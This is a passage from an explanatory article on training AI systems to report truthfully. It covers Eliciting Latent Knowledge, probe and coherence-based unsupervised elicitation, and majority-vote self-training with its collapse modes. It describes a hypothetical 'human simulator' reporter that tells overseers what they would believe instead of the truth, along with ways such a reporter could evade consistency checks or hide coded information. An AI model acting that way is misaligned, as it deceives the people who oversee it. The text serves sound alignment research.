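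But a reporter could simulate a more thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws. That reporter would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. Giving people better tools, including AI assistants, raises the standard a simulator must meet, but a reporter that simulates people with those tools might meet it.

Another proposal is to train the reporter in a computer simulation, where the trainer knows exactly where the diamond is. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* objects that it would be too hard to build a wide range of sufficiently realistic simulations. If the trainer used both simulated and real cases, the reporter might learn to translate in the simulated ones and to predict human opinion in the real ones.

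### Is simulation simpler to learn?

If no training question separates the two rules, which one the model learns may depend on which is simpler. A simulator needs a working model of human reasoning, while a translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor. Suppose describing human reasoning takes 1,000 units of information and the questions involve 50 concepts. The translator is then simpler if locating a concept takes fewer than 20 units on average. As the predictor gets larger, the information needed for translation can grow without limit, while simulating people still takes 1,000 units.

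Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. Their predictor represents every cell. The people in this imaginary world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they explain these counts with a few kinds of moving object. Each kind of object is an exact arrangement of cells, which the translator has to store in full. The translator's complexity therefore grows in proportion to the number of cells in the arrangement, while the complexity of people's rules about the objects grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, simulating people is simpler than translating.

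We don't know whether real models are like this. Honesty may be the most natural way to answer, because the predictor already has to represent what is happening and the reporter can read that information out. But a predictor trained on a world full of people probably also contains a model of human behaviour, and a reporter that can reuse it needs to learn little more to predict its judge. This seems especially relevant to language models, which are first trained to predict what people write.

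A reporter can be a "human simulator" without wanting to please people, simply by reasoning from the video much as a person would and making no use of the predictor's other calculations. It would then fail on hard questions because it lacked the information, and rewarding it for honesty on easy questions would not supply that information. The argument depends on which calculations the reporter uses. Predicting someone's opinion is an extra step that has no benefit over working out the answer when the labels are perfect, but it becomes worthwhile when the labels contain predictable mistakes.

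### Penalties on the reporter

Since the two reporters work differently, a trainer could penalize them based on how they reach their answers, which drops the premise that reward depends only on the answers. A penalty on computing time might favor the translator, because the simulator has to reconstruct a person's reasoning for every question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. The penalty could instead favor the simulator if the training questions are easy for people to reason about, because simulating that reasoning takes a fixed, modest amount of computation, and searching a predictor with ten trillion parts could take longer.

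A related penalty relies on the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor calculates the theft before the video, so a translator should be able to answer earlier than a simulator, which needs the video. But suppose a skilled thief first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the theft is still undecided. A reporter that answers as soon as it can predict either the truth or people's belief would therefore answer "safe" before the theft is decided.

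Consistency checks compare answers across many cases. Suppose a plan has a feature that looks harmless, such as repeatedly reading one part of the computer's memory, but gives a 49% chance of disabling the camera. The vault has an independent 1% chance of stopping the thief, so the diamond looks safe in about half of all cases. People don't know what the feature does and consider tampering and a successful defence equally unlikely, so when the diamond looks safe, they think the two explanations are equally probable.

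Averaged over all cases, the translator gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the diamond is safe. The simulator gives about 25% for each. If the simulator's two answers were independent, it would give both about 6% of the time, but it gives both in fewer than 1% of cases, because people who accept one explanation see no need for the other. A check could penalise this unexplained correlation.

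A dishonest reporter could pass the check by adjusting its answers until the correlation disappeared. To do this, it would need to find where people's expectations were wrong. That might take a lot of computing, but a model of intermediate size could perhaps do it with little. Christiano and colleagues call this counterargument "very far from watertight", and think some consistency check might give honesty a real advantage.

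In the two months after publication, the Alignment Research Center invited other people to propose solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 across 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. The prizes went to proposals that overcame all the counterexamples already published, but the organisation found new counterexamples to each of the main ideas.

The most common winning idea was to reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI with some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. A simulator's answers should be less useful, because they contain only what people could infer from the video. But a reporter could help the second AI without being honest, by hiding coded information in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

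Another prize-winning idea uses a series of nearly identical thefts, in which the thief puts up a screen showing a safe diamond a little faster each time. The camera catches the screen going up in the first nine thefts but not in the tenth. The simulator's answer then jumps from "stolen" to "safe", although almost nothing in the world has changed, so a trainer could penalise sudden jumps. But if the predictor stored its information as sentences, the penalty would also fall on an honest translator. Its answers would jump too, because inserting "not" is a small edit that greatly changes what a sentence describes.

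A third winner proposed training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, starting with one so simple that translation is the easiest rule to learn. Each new reporter would need only a small adjustment to stay honest. This fails if a predictor acquires a new way of representing the world, because the reporter must then learn a second translation all at once, and simulating people may be easier to learn.

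These counterexamples are all thought experiments, and most assume that simulating people is much easier than translating. If that assumption is false for the models people actually build, a modest penalty might be enough. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Researchers have also tested how well honesty carries over in existing models. In easy-to-hard generalisation, trainers give a model correct labels for easy questions and hope that it will also answer hard ones correctly. In weak-to-strong generalisation, which Burns and colleagues proposed in 2023, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels, in the hope that it will do better than the supervisor. However, the strong model may learn to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes.

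Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested an easy-to-hard method that uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers the model computes on its way to an output). They trained the probe on easy labelled statements comparing the sizes of things, then used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. The score is the chance that the probe rates a random safe sequence higher than a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. The probe reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. An unsupervised probe reached 0.75 on the smaller model when half its training examples were malicious, so the model's activations contained useful information that the probe trained on easy statements did not use.

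Researchers can also plant errors in a model, as Mallen and colleagues did in 2024 with their "quirky" language models. For example, they might train a model to give wrong sums whenever a certain name appears in the question, and test whether a probe can still find the right sum. The training creates a known gap between what the model outputs and what it could work out. But a planted error may leave clearer traces in the activations than one that develops over long training on human labels.

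### Training without labels

Unsupervised elicitation uses no labels from people at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), in which a pretrained model labels a whole set of claims as true or false. ICM looks for the set of labels with the highest score

U = αP − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from the others. It is the sum, over all claims, of the log probability the model gives a claim's label after seeing the other labelled claims. I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem that are both marked true. α sets the balance between the two terms.

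There are 16 ways to label these four claims true or false: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Only four of the 16 avoid contradictions. Of those four, one favours honesty and cheating, and another favours lying and correct code. No single idea of harmlessness would predict all the labels in either of these. The remaining two favour either honesty and correct code or lying and cheating, and the model assigns a higher probability to honesty and correct code.

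Thousands of claims have too many possible combinations of labels to check, so ICM starts with about eight randomly labeled claims. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label that the other labels make most probable, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and, especially early on, some that lower it, to avoid getting stuck. Unlike a majority vote among answers to one question, ICM makes the labels of different questions support each other.

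Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the labels. The table compares their accuracy with that of models trained on reference labels or on GPT-4o's labels. It also includes contrast-consistent search (CCS), an earlier unsupervised probe that looks for opposite scores on contradictory statements. The reference labels are correct answers, except for Alpaca, where they are human annotators' choices.

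| Task | Reference labels | ICM | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school arithmetic (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Rejecting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the better reply (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Identifying an author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | not reported |

The results looked so good that the researchers suspected the labels had leaked. They reran the method on a new file containing the data without the labels, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

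The gender task is the closest to the case of a judge who cannot tell which answer is correct. The model saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the man's. Five human annotators were right only 60% of the time on the test posts, and their labels for the training posts were 53.8% accurate. Llama did worse with those human labels as examples than with ICM's labels, so weak supervision limited a stronger model. ICM's labels worked about as well as the correct ones.

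In a larger test, ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, and Wen and colleagues used the labels to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and code. But the scores came from another reward model, so a policy that was good at predicting what a judge accepts would also score well.

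ICM can find only ideas that are already prominent in the model. In a test that defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the poems revealed that preference. A harder problem for honesty is that labels based on popular opinion could also score well, since what most people believe is fairly consistent and predictable too. It is encouraging that ICM mostly chose the truth over common misconceptions on TruthfulQA. But informed people know the answers to those questions, so a model that predicted informed opinion would have done equally well.

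*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats them as a search for the set of answers with the shortest description under the pretrained model, and shows that they succeed when the model closely approximates the process that generated the data. Coherence is then a kind of complexity penalty, so the earlier objection applies. For a model trained on human writing, the simplest coherent set of answers may be the true one or the one that people would give.

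### Failures on less convenient data

The 2026 experiments by Canavan and colleagues suggest that unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods often learn a more prominent feature instead of truth. In one experiment, each arithmetic problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and a character in the prompt agreed with one of them at random. Most of the methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2, probably because these features are less prominent in the model.

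Another test used political statements that fact-checkers had rated for accuracy. Nearly every method's predictions matched a statement's political leaning more closely than its accuracy, even when the prompt asked whether the statement was true. The exception was a group of methods that combined many probes.

Methods also did poorly when the training data had too few wrong or harmful examples. When 99% or 100% of the command sequences in training were safe, no method that used them scored higher than 0.75 at ranking safe sequences above malicious ones. A trainer without labels may not notice this imbalance.

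The methods also failed to show when a question had no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed arithmetic solutions with political value judgements, which are neither correct nor incorrect. A good method would give extreme scores to the arithmetic and middling scores to the politics, so nearly all the variation would come from the arithmetic. For every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method, the arithmetic accounted for less than 60% of the variation. About 50% would mean similar confidence on both.

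Combining several probes, or combining easy labelled examples with unsupervised training, helped only in some cases. These results do not directly contradict ICM's, because the researchers did not test methods that fine-tune the model. They replaced ICM with a prompting method that needs less compute and that earlier work had found to produce labels of similar accuracy. They also did not test weak-to-strong methods, and some of their mixtures, such as arithmetic with political opinions, are unlike what a trainer would normally use.

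### Why hidden labels only imitate the real case

All of these experiments use questions whose answers somebody already knows. The researchers hide the answers during training, then use them to score the model. This favours questions that people were able to settle. On those questions, an honest model would give the same answers as one that predicts what a well-informed person would say, so a high score could come from either.

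Hidden labels can also influence the method itself. A CCS probe separates statements into two groups without indicating which group is true. In the experiments, researchers chose whichever direction gave the better score, so a probe that ranked statements correctly 30% of the time would count as 70%. Canavan and colleagues also chose which layer of the model to read by testing CCS on labelled arithmetic. A trainer with no labels could not make either choice this way. The resulting probe might mark true statements as false, and the trainer would not discover the mistake until the answers caused visible harm.

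A test comes closer to the real case when its labels come from a source other than the judge, such as the bloggers' own accounts of their gender. The outcomes of forecast events are another such source. A trainer could record a judge's forecasts of 1,000 yes-or-no events, wait for the outcomes, and look at the events the judge got wrong, say 200. A policy that predicted the judge perfectly would be wrong on all 200, while an honest policy with better information would get some of them right.

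A policy that passes this test might still be predicting what better-informed people will eventually conclude. The Alignment Research Center considered training on the verdicts of increasingly careful judges, in the hope that the policy would extrapolate to the truth. It objected that the policy might instead learn to simulate a judge somewhat better than any of them, who could still miss some kinds of tampering. Later labels could not expose that policy's mistakes on questions that nobody will ever settle.

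## Rewarding agreement among the model's own answers

A trainer with no labels and no judge can still compare the policy's answers with one another. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this by majority vote. The policy answers a question perhaps 16 times, and a program extracts the final answer from each response. The most frequent final answer becomes the pseudo-label, and training then proceeds as in RLVR, with the pseudo-label in place of an answer key. The updated policy votes again the next time the question comes up, so the pseudo-label can change during training. "Test-time" means that the policy trains on the very questions it has to answer. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of reward in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*

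The gains can be large. On MATH-500, TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote over 64 answers from 66.4% to 85.2%, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026). A single answer from the trained model was also right more often than the majority vote had been before training.

### Why a vote can help, and when it cannot

A majority vote is often more accurate than a single sampled answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the policy gives the right one 60% of the time. The majority of 15 samples is then right about 79% of the time, and the majority of 45 about 91%. Training on the majority therefore rewards the right answer in most rounds, and the policy can learn to give in one attempt an answer that previously required a vote. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with well under half the votes if the wrong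 votes are spread across several answers.

If the policy is right only 40% of the time, the same arithmetic works in reverse, and the majority of 45 samples is right only about 9% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two sources of error. Let B be 1 if the policy's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the chance that a sampled vote picks some other answer than the most probable one. With two possible answers, the chance of a wrong pseudo-label is

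B + (1 − 2B)V

More samples shrink V towards zero, which leaves B. A larger vote makes the pseudo-label more stable but cannot correct a policy that prefers the wrong answer. Without outside information, a trainer cannot tell which questions have B = 1.

When the most common answer is wrong, voting can give most of the samples the wrong reward. For example, of 16 samples for one question, seven give the same wrong answer, five give the right one, and the other four each give a different wrong answer. The vote rewards the seven and rejects the five, so 12 of the 16 samples (75%) get the wrong reward. The index J from the analysis of wrong labels is −7/11 for this question. Each sample with the most common answer gets an advantage of +1.13, and every other sample, including the five that are right, gets −0.88.

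A softer rule pays each answer its share of the votes. The popular wrong answer then earns 7/16, the right answer 5/16, and the others 1/16 each. The average distance from the correct rewards of 1 and 0 is

(7 × 7/16 + 5 × 11/16 + 4 × 1/16) / 16 ≈ 0.42

This is well below the 0.75 of the hard vote, but the popular wrong answer still gets the highest reward. Under GRPO, its advantage is +0.89, compared with +0.05 for the right answer and −1.62 for the other four. The soft rule therefore avoids penalizing the right answer but still reinforces the wrong one more strongly.

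Other methods reward confidence directly instead of using a vote. Self-certainty, the reward used in INTUITOR, is higher for responses in which the policy is more confident. Entropy minimisation gives a higher reward when the policy's probabilities for the words of its answer are concentrated on a few choices. Both can score a single response without comparing final answers, so they also apply to essays. They share the vote's weakness, because a confident mistake gets a higher reward than a hesitant correct answer.

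### Measuring the self-confirming loop

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines three measures of what goes wrong. One of these, reward noise, is the average of |r − r*|, where r is the reward a response receives and r* is the reward it should have received. Reward noise is 0.75 for the hard vote above and 0.42 for the soft one.

Coupling measures how closely the reward follows the policy's own opinion. Let r̃ be the reward that the policy's own samples would give the response. Coupling is

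1 − average of |r − r̃|

It equals 1 when the policy votes on its own answers, whether the vote is hard or soft, and is lower when part of the reward comes from another source.

The measure of skew compares rewards that are too low with rewards that are too high. If U is the average under-reward, O the average over-reward, and p the share of right answers, the skew is

U/O − p/(1 − p)

The second term is the ratio that would result if errors were equally common among right and wrong answers. A negative skew means a lean towards over-reward. On the example question alone, the skew of the hard vote is 5/7 − 5/11, or about +0.26, because the vote rejects every right answer but rewards only seven of the eleven wrong ones. The lean towards over-reward appears when questions with right and wrong majorities are pooled. If a second question has 14 right answers among 16 samples and the vote makes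 no mistakes on it, the two questions together have 19 right answers and 13 wrong ones, and the skew becomes 5/7 − 19/13, or about −0.75.

To separate the three effects, Yuan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on synthetic arithmetic problems with known answers. They started with correct rewards and introduced one kind of error at a time. More noise slowed training, lowered the final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. At the same level of noise, over-rewarding wrong answers did more damage than under-rewarding right ones, which fits the earlier coding experiment in which a lenient verifier did more harm than a strict one. Coupling strengthened whatever the majority favoured, so it improved training on questions where the majority was right and worsened it where the majority was wrong. When the model trained on its own votes, noise accumulated and the errors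 shifted towards over-rewarding wrong answers.

Their remedy is an ensemble of two copies of the policy, which train on different questions but both answer every question and vote together. Suppose one model gives a particular wrong answer five times in eight and the right answer twice, while the other gives that wrong answer once and the right one five times. Voting with the first model alone would reward the wrong answer, but the pooled vote favours the right answer by seven to six. The method also moves from soft rewards towards hard ones as the ensemble becomes more confident, and uses fewer of the majority's responses when the vote is split. At the end, it merges the two models' parameters into one model.

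The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The last column counts a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts is right. Co-rewarding is a variant that uses the votes on a question to set the pseudo-label for a reworded version of it, and vice versa.

| Reward | One attempt | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7% | 54.8% |
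| The model's own verdicts as judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Share of votes | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| INTUITOR | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Ensemble | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| True labels | 38.9% | 55.5% |

Yuan and colleagues report that the ensemble does 6.2% better than the best self-rewarding baseline and 3.6% worse than using true labels, in relative terms. The absolute gaps are 2.2 and 1.4 percentage points. The soft vote did much worse than the hard vote despite having less noise on the example question, so low noise alone does not make a reward good. An ensemble also helps less when its members make the same mistakes, as two copies of one model may well do.

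The last column shows that every self-rewarded model solved fewer problems in eight attempts than the untrained model did, a decline that single-attempt accuracy does not measure. Training had therefore made the answers less varied and lost some correct ones that the model used to reach occasionally.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, found the same pattern when they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct directly on test questions. Across five benchmarks, majority voting raised the model's single-attempt accuracy from 27.6% to 33.2% but lowered the share of problems it solved when given several attempts from 46.3% to 37.0%. The paper reports a drop in average accuracy from 36.9% to 35.1%, but that figure combines the two measures.

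### Collapse onto one answer

Longer training can eliminate the gains. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling eight answers per question. Each answer earned a reward of 1 for matching the majority and another 1 for using the required format. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, the model answered "1" to nearly every question, and its remaining accuracy matched the share of questions whose correct answer was 1, about 2.4%.

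The reasoning sometimes stayed correct even as the final answers got worse. In one case, a model trained by majority vote was asked for the sum of two numbers. It correctly worked out −5/3, then gave 1 as its final answer.

A wrong majority on one question does not by itself explain why the same answer spreads to all the others. Ye and colleagues trace the spread to shared parameters. In their simplified model, each possible answer has a score that depends partly on the question and partly on a constant bias, which is the same for every question. After one group of G responses, the update to an answer's bias is proportional to

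(1/G) × the sum of the advantages of the responses that gave it

If "1" wins a vote with five of eight responses, each of the five has an advantage of +0.77 and the push on the bias is +0.48. This makes "1" slightly more probable on every question, which helps it win votes on other questions. Answers that are common in mathematics, such as 1, probably start out more likely to win.

The KL penalty does little to stop this because it adds up over all the words of a response, so changing the one or two words that state the answer incurs a much smaller penalty than rewriting hundreds of words of reasoning. Consistent with this explanation, divergence from the starting model rose sharply on the answer during training and much more slowly on the reasoning. Once the policy always gives the same answer, the votes produce no update that could undo the collapse. The analysis proves that such a state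 attracts nearby policies, but not that every run will reach it.

A stronger model delays the decline. Over ten passes through the training questions, Qwen3-14B-Base rose from 76.3% on the validation problems to a peak of 79.8%, then fell to 75.1%, slightly below its starting point.

Models trained with confidence rewards also collapse, but in different ways. With self-certainty as the reward, the small Qwen model ended up repeating itself confidently. When Ye and colleagues used an entropy reward on open-ended writing tasks, the policy learned to answer almost every task with three dots, which earned a high reward because they are highly predictable.

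### Early lock-in

Even without a general collapse, training tends to make the model settle on one answer to each question. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied this on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once one option reached a probability of 95%. In the question sets they trained on for 300 steps, 1,792 questions were decided, and no other option later overtook the winner on any of them.

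The outcome often depends on a few early samples. Suppose two options start with nearly equal probabilities. If the weaker one happens to win the first few votes, the rewards make it more probable, it wins more votes, and the accident becomes permanent. In the simplest case, where updates to one option do not directly affect the scores of the others, the runner-up wins with a probability of about

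P(Z > gap / (s√η))

Here the gap is the initial difference between the two options' logits, η is the effective step size, s measures the accumulated noise of the votes, and Z is a standard normal variable. In one simulated question, the runner-up won 30% of the time. By the formula, cutting the step size to a quarter would double the ratio on the right-hand side and lower that chance to about 15%. Smaller steps therefore make the initial leader more likely to win, whether or not it is the correct answer.

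In a real network, options share parameters, and the less popular options also affect which one wins. As they lose probability, their updates can lower the probability of whichever leading option shares more parameters with them. The simple formula ignores this effect, and Hwang and colleagues had to multiply its step size by 12 to 40 to fit real training. A fuller simulation, based on measurements taken before training and with no constants fitted to the results, predicted the winners better than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes. The experiments covered only three models and single-token answers, so they provide weaker evidence about long solutions with many possible endings.

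Hwang and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Lin and colleagues that the right answer often persists for a while among a minority of the model's answers, after which a wrong majority is almost irreversible. Any correction therefore has to come early. On a hard question, the answer that is most common at first may well be wrong, and by the time the training reward is high, the correct minority answers are gone.

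### When wrong votes cancel out

These accounts make TTRL's success look puzzling, because if voting only strengthens the answer a policy already prefers, training should never turn a wrong majority into a right one. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He et al., 2026, presented at ICLR) argues that self-generated rewards reinforce existing preferences regardless of correctness. On that view, such training can scale only as far as the model's initial preferences are right.

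Wilson and colleagues object that this reasoning considers one question at a time, while training adds up the updates from a batch of questions and applies them to shared parameters. In their measurements, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the policy's answers to it, and the rest came from other questions. A wrong pseudo-label therefore matters little unless many other wrong pseudo-labels change the parameters in the same direction.

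The difference resembles that between 100 steps in random directions, which typically end about 10 steps from the start, and 100 steps in one direction. Suppose that a batch has B questions, that a share ε have wrong pseudo-labels, and that each error is as large as a typical update from a true label. Let ρ be the average alignment between the true-label updates of different questions, and ρₑ the average alignment between the errors. The sideways push R from the errors, relative to the length of the true-label update, then satisfies

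R² = ε × [1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ]

Wilson and colleagues measured values close to ε = 0.3 and ρ = 0.02 on questions with a correct majority. With these values, if the errors are unrelated (ρₑ = 0), R falls from about 0.22 for a batch of 256 to about 0.04 for a batch of 10,000, because unrelated errors average out. If the errors are as well aligned as the true signal, R only falls from about 0.35 to about 0.30, because shared errors persist however large the batch is.

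To test this, the researchers computed the updates that votes and true labels would produce from the same responses. They then measured the cosine of the angle between the two updates, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. After correction for sampling noise, which can push an estimate slightly above 1, the estimated cosine was between 0.997 and 1.013 for five models from the Qwen and Llama families, so the two updates pointed the same way on average. Flipping 20% of the true rewards at random also did not change the direction. Flipping 20% by a shared rule, which penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, reduced the cosine to 0.29, and flipping 31% this way reduced it to −0.13.

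Confidence rewards did somewhat worse than votes because a preference for confident responses applies to every question. For the smallest Qwen model, the plain INTUITOR reward had a cosine of 0.90, and correcting for response length raised it to 0.97. On the Llama models, the cosine was only 0.76 to 0.79 even with the correction.

Wilson and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base by majority vote for 20 steps. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, none of which were used in training. Afterwards, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would have changed. It became wrong on only 4.4% of the problems where it had been right. Training on other questions had therefore corrected some wrong majorities.

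The evidence is incomplete for the cases where not knowing the correct answer matters most. The comparison of update directions excludes questions on which all 16 responses were right or all were wrong, because true labels produce no update on them. These made up 92 of the 256 questions in the main model's first batch. If all the responses are wrong but disagree, the vote still rewards one of the wrong answers, and the cosine does not include the resulting update.

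On all of MATH-500, training the model on majority votes raised the accuracy of its majority answer over 64 attempts from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on true labels raised it to 84.5%. Training on votes mostly taught the model to reach its existing majority answer in one attempt.

Errors also began to build up over time. The cosine similarity between errors at different steps averaged 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the true signal and 0.001 for a random reward. A shared direction this weak matters little over nine steps but can become important over hundreds. Ye and colleagues trained for about 350 steps and returned to each question six times, and the answer "1" is the kind of error that many questions share. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Votes can stand in for true labels as long as mistakes differ from question to question, which is more likely in short runs with large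 batches of new, varied questions. Votes should be a poorer substitute when many questions lead to the same mistake, or when the policy trains repeatedly on the same few questions.

### Which models can learn from their own votes

The starting model also matters. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, such as finding the largest island on a grid. With majority voting, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, made lasting gains, and only on mathematics and science questions. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

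Llama's responses to mathematics problems stayed more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety did not explain the failures. Llama's written reasoning often failed to support even its correct answers, and Rahman and colleagues conclude that the model was memorising answers. Agreement is less informative in that case, because several responses can end in the same number without having reached it by separate lines of reasoning.

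To test whether this was the cause, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems with full written reasoning before starting reinforcement learning. The model could then improve through majority voting, and it improved more if it had first been trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Training on the same problems with only the final solutions did not have this effect. However, the method relied on known answers, since the researchers kept only examples whose reasoning ended in the correct answer. It would be harder to repeat in a field with few worked solutions.

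### Blocking the shortcut

Because collapse begins with the answer, Ye and colleagues leave the answer out of the update. The vote still sets the reward, but training changes only the probabilities of the reasoning and the formatting. The policy can then earn more reward only by reasoning in ways that lead to the popular answer, not by directly raising the probability of "1". When the researchers applied a quarter of the usual update to the answer, training stayed stable. Half the usual update caused a gradual decline, and three-quarters caused a rapid collapse.

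They combine this masking with soft rewards and a way to enlarge the vote with little extra compute. The policy takes two of its own solutions as input and outputs a final answer without writing new reasoning. Eight solutions form 56 ordered pairs, so the vote grows from eight answers to 64. Sampling 64 full solutions instead took more than three times as long and gave a slightly lower average score. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks that cover mathematics, programming, instruction-following and general knowledge.

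| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Masked method | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 32.6 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

The masked method came close to training on true labels for all three models and did not collapse over ten passes through the data. Scores were much lower on three mathematics contests that Qwen2.5-7B could not have memorised because they were published after its release. The masked method averaged 3.3%, majority voting 2.2% and training on true labels 4.2%.

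Masking removes a shortcut but adds no information about which answer is right. On the 16-sample question, reasoning that leads to the popular wrong answer still gets the highest reward. When Ye and colleagues had separate reward models score the reasoning steps instead of masking, all three training runs collapsed, two to 0% and one to 2.2%.

### Choosing questions and adding true labels

A trainer can also give less weight to split votes. Wang and colleagues make smaller updates on questions where the vote is split, and their method matched or beat the best earlier one in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. It would make a smaller update on the 16-sample question, since the winner has only 44% of the votes. If 15 of the 16 samples had given the wrong answer, the method would have made a larger update toward it, because a split shows only that new samples might produce a different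 winner, not whether the current winner is correct.

The same signal can help a trainer choose which questions to label when only a few true labels are available. Suppose that decisive votes are right 95% of the time and split votes 50% of the time. Labelling 20 split questions would correct about ten pseudo-labels, while labelling 20 decisive ones would correct about one. Hwang and colleagues' results add a reason to label split questions early, while chance can still settle them either way. But more voting won't reveal the few mistakes among the decisive votes, and these may follow a common pattern, so it would be sensible to label some decisive questions at random too.

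A small set of true labels can be enough to train on. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeatedly on only eight labelled mathematics problems. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 29.7 points before the training reward levelled off. At that stage, a run with 2,048 labelled problems was no better on average on two mathematics benchmarks. Part of the gain may have come from learning the answer format. Choosing the eight problems also required more true answers, which the researchers used to select a pool of suitable difficulty. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 10.8 points from eight problems, and its reward levelled off after 55 steps, compared with 302 for the Qwen model.

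True labels can also outweigh false ones in the same batch. In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced a share of the labels with the model's most frequent wrong answer, the label a wrong majority would supply. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when 70% of the labels were wrong. At 50%, the Llama models got worse, as did performance on the graph puzzles. These false labels stayed fixed, whereas votes change with the policy, so the experiment is an easier test than a real self-confirming loop.

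The number of true labels a trainer needs probably depends on when they are introduced. When a policy is close to collapse, seven of eight responses to a question might answer "1" while one gives the right answer. In Ye and colleagues' simplified model, such a question raises the bias towards "1" by 0.33 if it is unlabelled and lowers it by 0.33 if it is labelled. Labelled questions would therefore have to make up half the batch, or be weighted more heavily in the update, to stop the drift. At the start of training, the model's mistakes differ from question to question, so there is much less shared drift to counteract, and a small share of true labels could be enough.

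A trainer who keeps the labels out of the rewards can still use them to decide when to stop. Ye and colleagues did this for the methods that collapsed, reporting the version of each that scored best on labelled validation problems. The majority-vote scores in their table are therefore higher than a trainer without any labels could count on. A hundred labelled questions would be more than enough to detect a fall from 44.0% to 2.4%. The 14-billion-parameter model's fall from 79.8% to 75.1% is harder to detect. If the trainer drew a fresh set of questions for each check, each set would need more than 600 questions for the fall to be twice its standard error.

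When nobody can answer the questions, the true labels used for validation have to come from other questions that people can answer. These labels can reveal a general collapse, since a policy that answers "1" to everything will fail on the answerable questions too. But they would not reveal a misconception that affects only the unanswerable questions, because the model's answers would still agree and the validation score would stay high.

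## When giving an answer helps to make it true

Later events can provide labels for questions that no judge can settle, and these labels are harder to game than a judge's verdict or a vote. However, people may react to a forecast in ways that change the event, and training can then reward an answer that leaves everyone worse off.

### What makes an answer self-fulfilling

An answer is self-fulfilling when someone who can affect the outcome learns of the answer and responds in a way that makes it more likely to come true, as with the earlier forecast that a drug trial would fail. This affects training only if the trainer scores the answer on the changed outcome.

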